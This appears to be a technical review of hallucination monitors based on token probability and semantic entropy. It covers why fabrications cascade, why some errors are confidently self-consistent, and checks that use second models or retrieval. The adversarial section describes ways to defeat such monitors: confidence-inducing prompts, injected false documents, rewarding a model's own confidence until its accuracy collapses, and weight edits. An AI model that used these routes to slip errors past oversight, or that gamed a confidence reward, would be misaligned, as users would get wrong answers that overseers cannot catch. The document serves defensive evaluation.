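Suppose a model writes a biography of Adam Kalai, gives his birthday as 15 June, and adds that his star sign is Gemini. The date may have had a probability of 0.005, so the monitor can flag it. But Gemini follows from the date, so it may have a probability of 0.99 even though it's also made up. Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, including earlier fabrications.

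Sampling can fail in the same way. If the monitor generates new continuations from the text that includes the invented date, 15 June, it will get Gemini every time. If it prompts the model for Kalai's star sign in a new conversation, without that date, the answers should vary again.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often one unsupported claim follows another. Qwen3 models wrote long answers on 401 topics, and a Claude model with web search checked the claims. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3 8B's next claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim and 50% after an unsupported one. For the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, the figures were 74% and 80%. Unsupported claims may cluster partly because some parts of an answer can cover more obscure material than others.

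Chakrabarti explains the pattern by comparing the model with a stronger reference model. For each possible next token x, let

δ(x) = log p(x) − log r(x)

where p is the model's probability and r is the reference model's. Averaging over tokens drawn from the model gives

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Chakrabarti calls the first part bias and the second risk. The average of δ equals the cross-entropy between the two models minus the model's own token entropy. On this account, entropy can reflect some of the bias but none of the risk.

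Suppose the model gives 1847 a probability of 0.9 and 1874 a probability of 0.1. If the reference model has the same probabilities, δ is always zero, so its average and variance are also zero. If the reference model swaps them, the average of δ is 1.76 and its variance is 1.74. The model's entropy is 0.33 in both cases.

In the example, both parts of the error changed while entropy stayed the same. This suggests a simpler conclusion than Chakrabarti's, that a monitor can't measure either part without the reference model. The claim that no part of the risk can be seen from the model alone is also slightly too strong, because the variance of δ includes the variance of the model's own log-probabilities, which a monitor could calculate. Error is measured against the reference model rather than the truth. The reference is usually a larger model from the same family, such as Qwen3 14B or 32B, and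 if both models have learned the same mistake, the measured error is zero.

Token entropy and the standard deviation of δ behave differently once a fabrication starts. At Qwen3 8B's first unsupported claim, token entropy rose from 0.57 to 1.39, then lost half of that increase in less than one token. The standard deviation of δ rose from 0.75 to 1.51 and took more than four tokens to lose half of its increase. Both then settled slightly above their original levels, so the model looks more certain than it should for perhaps the length of a phrase.

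Chakrabarti also computed semantic entropy for the first fabrication in a run and for those that directly followed another.

| Model | First fabrication | Follow-on fabrications | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 34% |

There were almost four times as many follow-on fabrications as first ones, so a weakness in detecting them could matter a lot. But the lower average doesn't measure how many a monitor would miss, and one with a threshold of 0.1 might still flag most fabrications of both kinds. The comparison also leaves out supported claims. If these also score lower later in an answer, the monitor may distinguish fabrications from them just as well there as it does earlier.

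The low scores may come from samples that never mentioned the fabrication, rather than from samples that agreed with it. Chakrabarti sorted 25 separate answers to the same prompt by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and took the entropy of those three groups. Other answers often never mention a follow-on detail. If one answer contradicts the detail and the other 24 do neither, the entropy is only 0.17. SelfCheckGPT's best variant, which counts how many samples support a claim, would give the same detail the worst possible score because none do.

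There is some causal evidence that disagreement between the models contributes to unsupported claims. Chakrabarti ran the larger model alongside the smaller one and adjusted the smaller one's probabilities to reduce the variance of δ without changing its average. This lowered the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. Those figures are upper limits because Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results.

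### Whether better models leave more confident errors

Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Self-consistent errors can therefore become a larger share of all errors even when their number doesn't grow. For example, if varied errors fall from 300 to 100 per 1,000 questions and self-consistent errors stay at 50, the self-consistent share rises from 14% to 33%.

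Other comparisons between smaller and larger models give mixed results. In Huang and colleagues' results, 13% of the errors made by the chat version of Qwen3 8B had a mean probability of at least 0.95, compared with 16% for Qwen3 14B. But the share fell from 11% for Mistral 7B to 5% for Mistral Nemo 12B. Simhi and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version, or slightly more so.

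If confident errors made up a growing share of all errors as models grew, semantic entropy should get steadily worse at detecting errors. OATML found no such decline between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Pawar and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 mini and the more capable GPT-5.4 don't show one either. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 with both models on finance and law questions, and its AUROC was higher with GPT-5.4 on HotpotQA (0.62, up from 0.50). The AUROC of von Neumann entropy, which skips the grouping step, rose from 0.47 to 0.75 on financial summaries. Pawar and colleagues caution that these results don't show that greater capability caused the improvement.

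I think the share of errors that are confident probably rises with size within some model families, because Tan and colleagues counted the errors directly, while the AUROCs are only indirect evidence. But the newest model tested is GPT-5.4, so an operator with a later model should count its unanimous errors instead of assuming a trend.

### Checks that bring in outside information

Remedies that reuse the same model don't help much. Huang and colleagues tried five: warning the model in the prompt, asking it to correct itself, comparing samples, contrasting its layers, and setting an entropy threshold. When they required each remedy to keep at least 97% of the correct answers, none removed more than about 8% of the confident errors.

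Tan and colleagues tested using a second model to check the original model's answers. They passed each finished answer through the second model, trained a small classifier on its hidden states, and combined the classifier's output with that of a similar classifier for the original model. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA, with separate test sets for self-consistent and varied errors.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, self-consistent | Llama 3.1 8B, varied | Qwen2.5 14B, self-consistent | Qwen2.5 14B, varied |
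|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Classifier on the model's own hidden states | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| The same, plus a second model | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly at detecting the self-consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for agreeing across samples. The drop in performance for token probability and P(True) is more informative, since neither was used in the selection. P(True) still does better than chance because it comes from asking the model a new question, and the output distributions for that question can differ between correct and wrong answers even when those for the original questions match.

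The classifiers do better because they use information in the hidden states that the output probabilities leave out, so the limit argument doesn't apply to them. Huang and colleagues concluded that hidden states give no early warning of a confident error, but they only converted the states at each layer into next-token predictions. A classifier trained to find errors can use other patterns in the states.

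A larger second model improved detection more. For Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, the AUROC was 0.83 with its own hidden states alone. Adding those of a 3-billion-parameter model raised it to between 0.84 and 0.85, and adding those of Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88. Llama's hidden states alone gave 0.87, so most of the benefit came from the larger model. The method requires access to hidden states and labelled errors. When Tan and colleagues trained the classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the other, the AUROCs on self-consistent errors were usually lower, though the second model still helped.

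An operator without labels can use the gap between the two models' token probabilities. Chakrabarti's version separated supported from unsupported text with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. A simpler method is to ask a second model the original question and compare answers. The 9.6% overlap between Qwen and Llama suggests that the second model will rarely repeat the same confident error. However, a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and a weak second model will disagree with many correct answers.

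Retrieval should work well for an error like the Java Trench, because any encyclopedia gives the right ocean. OATML suggests adding search or retrieval, but didn't test it on consistent errors. Retrieval will help less with popular misconceptions, since the search may return pages that repeat them. For a question with a false premise, the system has to search for the premise as well as the answer. The model may also fail to use what the search returns, as in the central bank example, so a separate step should compare the answer with the source.

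Running code is a good way to check calculations and programs. It exposes a wrong sum however confident the model was, and a failed test is strong evidence that a program has a bug. But if the model wrongly lists a carrot as a fruit, code that adds up the fruit will include the carrot and give the wrong total.

All these checks have to run on answers the monitor hasn't flagged. A system that searches or consults a second model only after a flag saves money but never checks a confident fabrication. The operator can instead check every answer on subjects where a mistake would be serious, and a random sample of the rest. Checking 5% of unflagged answers at random catches only about 5% of the confident fabrications among them, but it gives an estimate of how many are getting through.

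## Testing the monitor under adversarial pressure

The confident errors described so far arise without anyone trying to cause them. But people can also distort a monitor's score, on purpose or by accident. Token probabilities and sampled answers both come from the same distribution,

p(answer | user's text, documents; weights)

and different people control each part of it.

| Who | What they control | Why the score is exposed |
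|---|---|---|
| The user | The wording of the question and any instructions around it | A request about tone can change the probabilities without adding any facts |
| The author of a document, or of software that passes text to the model | What the model reads before answering | A false statement can become the most likely thing to repeat |
| The developer | The training objective | Training that rewards confidence raises the score directly |
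| Anyone who can edit the weights | The whole distribution | Edits can change the score without changing the answer |

None of these people needs to know that the monitor exists. A user may ask for firm answers because they find hedging annoying, and a document may simply be out of date.

### Chat history, typing errors and confidence prompts

Bakman and colleagues tested three changes to the user's text that leave the correct answer the same. They used trivia questions and school maths problems, with the same two models and the same scoring methods as in their threshold tests. They compared each method's prediction rejection ratio on the original and altered questions, and ran every experiment five times.

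The first change was to put three earlier questions and answers before each question, either of the same kind or from the other dataset. This did little or no harm to the detection methods, except for one that uses the model's attention patterns. With GPT-4o mini on maths, earlier maths problems improved the probability-based scores, perhaps because they served as worked examples.

The second change was a typing error, made by replacing, swapping, deleting or inserting a character at random. Most methods still performed well, even with two errors per question.

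The third was an instruction that pushed the model to sound certain. For Llama, they wrote one by hand. For GPT-4o mini, they had a model propose new versions over 15 rounds, tried each on 150 trivia questions from the training set, and kept the one that most reduced the performance of three chosen scores. These prompts lowered performance on both kinds of question. Probability-based scores got worse by the most, particularly with GPT-4o mini, while methods that compare sampled answers declined less. Two of the three scores used in the search also compare sampled answers, so the choice of target doesn't fully explain why those methods declined less.

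A likely explanation is that an instruction to sound certain changes the wording more than the facts. The model drops its hedges and uses more predictable phrases, which raises token probabilities. If it never learned a person's birthday, it may still give a different date each time it is sampled. Bakman and colleagues didn't test this, and they tried only one confidence prompt per model. An attacker could try more prompts, or search for ones that make the sampled answers agree.

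### Documents that contain a falsehood

Suppose an archive notice gives the wrong year, 1881, for the opening of the town's first railway station. Without the notice, the year varied across the model's ten samples, for a semantic entropy of 0.90. With the notice in the prompt, the model might give 1881 a probability of 0.98. There is then about an 82% chance that all ten samples will be 1881, which makes the semantic entropy zero. The answer isn't strictly a fabrication, because the document supports it, but the user gets a wrong date that the monitor won't flag.

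Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, measured this effect in Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar1 9B, a model built mainly for Arabic. They had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible but false passages for questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They then had each model answer each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with a correct passage and 15 times with a false one. Many questions got almost no correct answers when the passage was false.

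The most informative cases are questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with a false one. The uncertainty scores of these wrong answers clustered at low values, whereas uncertainty should have risen if it reflected the conflict between the passage and what the model had learned. The effect was strongest in Gemma and modest in Fanar.

This is good evidence that a false document can produce confident errors, but it doesn't show exactly how well a standard monitor would do. Zhou and colleagues computed uncertainty from the size of the largest logits and averaged only the tokens with the lowest uncertainty, so the average could leave out a doubtful name or date. They counted how many samples were wrong but didn't check whether the wrong answers agreed with one another. They also told the models to rely strictly on the sources, so a model that repeated a false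 passage was following instructions.

*Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary token entropy. The researchers imagined an attacker who controls something between the user and the model, such as a browser extension, and adds text to the question. They tested seven models, each on questions it had answered correctly without the added text. The added text was either a false statement about the subject, a statement about something else, or an instruction to answer wrongly. The table shows the results for three of the models on TriviaQA.

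| | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 2 13B | Phi-3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, original question | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Entropy, false statement | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Entropy, unrelated statement | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Entropy, instruction to answer wrongly | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy with the false statement | 61% | 36% | 31% |

The false statement made Phi-3.5 mini get 69% of these questions wrong, but its average entropy fell slightly. The instruction to answer wrongly is much easier to detect, probably because it leaves the model many wrong answers to choose from, while a false statement supplies just one. Some models resisted the false statement well, including GPT-4o, which still got 93% of the trivia questions right.

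These averages mix right and wrong answers. When Fastowski and colleagues separated them, the wrong answers had higher uncertainty, so ranking answers by uncertainty still partly worked. Their results are therefore less discouraging than those of Zhou and colleagues, though a threshold set on clean questions could still miss many wrong answers.

Irrelevant text is more likely than false text to change the score noticeably. *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to the ten that a search had returned, and both accuracy and certainty fell sharply on two of three tasks. True and relevant documents tend to raise confidence instead. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) looked at questions that models answered correctly with or without documents. Relevant documents significantly raised the log-probability of the answers in seven of twelve combinations of model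 and dataset. A rise in confidence after the model reads a document is therefore normal and can't show whether the document is true.

### Rewarding the model's own confidence

Developers sometimes use a model's own confidence as the training reward, because this needs no answer key. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) explain the effect of such a reward in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Suppose a sample earns one point if it matches the most common answer and zero otherwise, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the current probabilities. The best strategy is then to multiply the most common answer's probability by e^(1/λ) and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. At λ = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, if training reached the optimum in each of three rounds. Real training moves in the same direction but goes only part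 of the way each round. The reward doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong answer that starts out as the most common gets the same boost as a right one would.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B this way on a large set of maths problems. At first it matched a copy trained on the true answers on three competition sets. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse, to about 1,000 training steps. Four other confidence rewards led to similar declines. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, and rewarding low entropy made them repetitive. A monitor that used the same score as the reward would rate these answers highly.

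In another experiment, they trained the model on 25 maths problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether right or wrong. It corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. But training on problems the model mostly answered wrong sometimes helped it solve other problems, so sharpening isn't always harmful. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewards based on low entropy are informative only if the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence tracks correctness. The monitor also depends on confidence tracking correctness.

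van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, report that rewarding confidence can improve calibration. Their method, RLSF, generates ten solutions to each question and ranks them by the average gap between the two most likely tokens at each position in the final answer. It then trains the model to prefer the solutions with larger gaps. They tried two training methods, DPO and PPO, which trains a separate reward model on the rankings first. The table gives accuracy for the PPO version and the ECE for both.

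| Model and task | Accuracy before → after PPO | ECE before | ECE after PPO | ECE after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79% → 78% | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 54% → 59% | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98% → 99% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 86% → 88% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97% → 97% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
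| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54% → 61% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

PPO lowered the ECE in four of the six cases, while DPO raised it in five. The two largest improvements could have happened without the model getting better at recognising its errors. On ARC Easy, Gemma was right 97% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of its ECE of 0.16. The rest must have been underconfidence, which a reward for confidence would reduce. Phi-2's ECE fell by about 5 points while its accuracy rose by nearly 7, so the whole improvement could have come from better answers.

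These results are therefore compatible with those of He and colleagues, who listed the RLSF reward but didn't test it. Extra confidence helps calibration when a model starts underconfident, and accuracy can rise before it falls. van Niekerk and colleagues didn't report AUROC, so their results don't show whether a monitor would work better or worse after the training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), standard reinforcement learning improved the ECE of the model's stated confidence but worsened its AUROC. van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce confident errors that come from gaps in the training data.

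Some kinds of training on a model's own output do less damage. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), five rounds of self-training made a model more confident but barely changed its accuracy (from 0.573 to 0.567) or its AUROC (from 0.711 to 0.704). An operator could correct for the higher confidence by resetting the threshold.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with users might also distort its confidence. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3 8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. The model's ECE on ordinary multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the title overstates the result. The test questions also contained no planted answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how confident the model would be when a user suggested something false.

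An attacker is most powerful when they can change the model's weights. Min, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *CORVUS* that such an attacker can stop these signals from indicating whether an answer is correct.

### Testing and protecting the monitor

An operator can measure the effect of altered inputs by running each question twice, once as written and once with a change such as a typing error, a request for firm answers or a false document. Both answers need labels, because the change may affect the answer as well as its score. Bakman and colleagues compared clean and altered questions in this way, but their measure depends only on how the scores rank the answers. It would miss a prompt that raised confidence in every answer equally and so let fabrications pass a fixed threshold. The operator should also measure the share of fabrications caught at the threshold in use.

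Suppose a monitor catches 70% of wrong answers on clean questions, 68% with typing errors, 45% with a confidence prompt and 10% with a false document. The average is 48%, but anyone who wants a wrong answer to get through will use the false document, so the figure to plan around is the lowest, 10%, called worst-case recall. Bakman and colleagues measured recall when a threshold chosen on one dataset was applied to another, but not when someone had altered the input.

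The tests should include alterations that were not used to build the monitor. Fastowski and colleagues trained classifiers on entropy, perplexity and token probability to recognise altered questions. Classifiers built for a single type of attack had average AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95, while one meant to detect all three types averaged only 0.59. Even these figures may be too high, because all the unaltered examples had correct answers, so the classifiers could partly have learned to detect wrong answers instead of attacks.

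Combining token probabilities with sampling might help against confidence prompts, since those prompts degraded the sampling methods less. But Bakman and colleagues tested their combinations only on clean questions.

To detect false documents, the system can run the question through the model again without the untrusted text. If the model gives 1874 with high confidence on its own and 1881 with the notice in the prompt, the disagreement is a reason to check the notice. Zhou and colleagues found questions that models mostly answered correctly until the prompt included a false passage, which suggests that this comparison could work, but they didn't test it as a detector. It would also flag any document that correctly updated an old fact, such as a central bank's interest rate, and it wouldn't help with questions the model couldn't answer without the document. The same idea could help with confidence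 prompts if the system extracted the bare question and scored it under a fixed instruction, though Bakman and colleagues didn't try this.

Changing the first model's training or weights doesn't affect a score from a separate model. Tan and colleagues showed that a second model helps to detect errors that the first one repeats, but they used ordinary questions. Min and colleagues recommend evidence from other models or outside sources, but they didn't test either against their own attack. The second model shouldn't rely on the same untrusted document, because it may well repeat the same falsehood. Zhou and colleagues found that all three models they tested were vulnerable to false passages.

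Developers can also keep the monitor's score out of the training reward. He et al. provide the closest test of this. Their copy of Qwen trained on true answers avoided the collapse that rewarding agreement caused, but they measured only the model's accuracy, not how well a monitor worked on it afterwards. They also see promise in rewards from outside checks, such as running a program or verifying a proof. Whatever the reward, a penalty for moving away from the base model can limit the damage. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), Qwen2.5 3B had an ECE of 0.210 after training without such a constraint and about 0.13 with either of two constrained methods.

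Leaving the score out of the reward may not be enough if developers use the score to choose between versions of a model. A team that trains twenty versions and releases the one with the fewest flags is also selecting for a low score, and that version may fabricate less or may just be more confident. Labelling a fresh sample of each version's answers, including those the monitor didn't flag, would show which.
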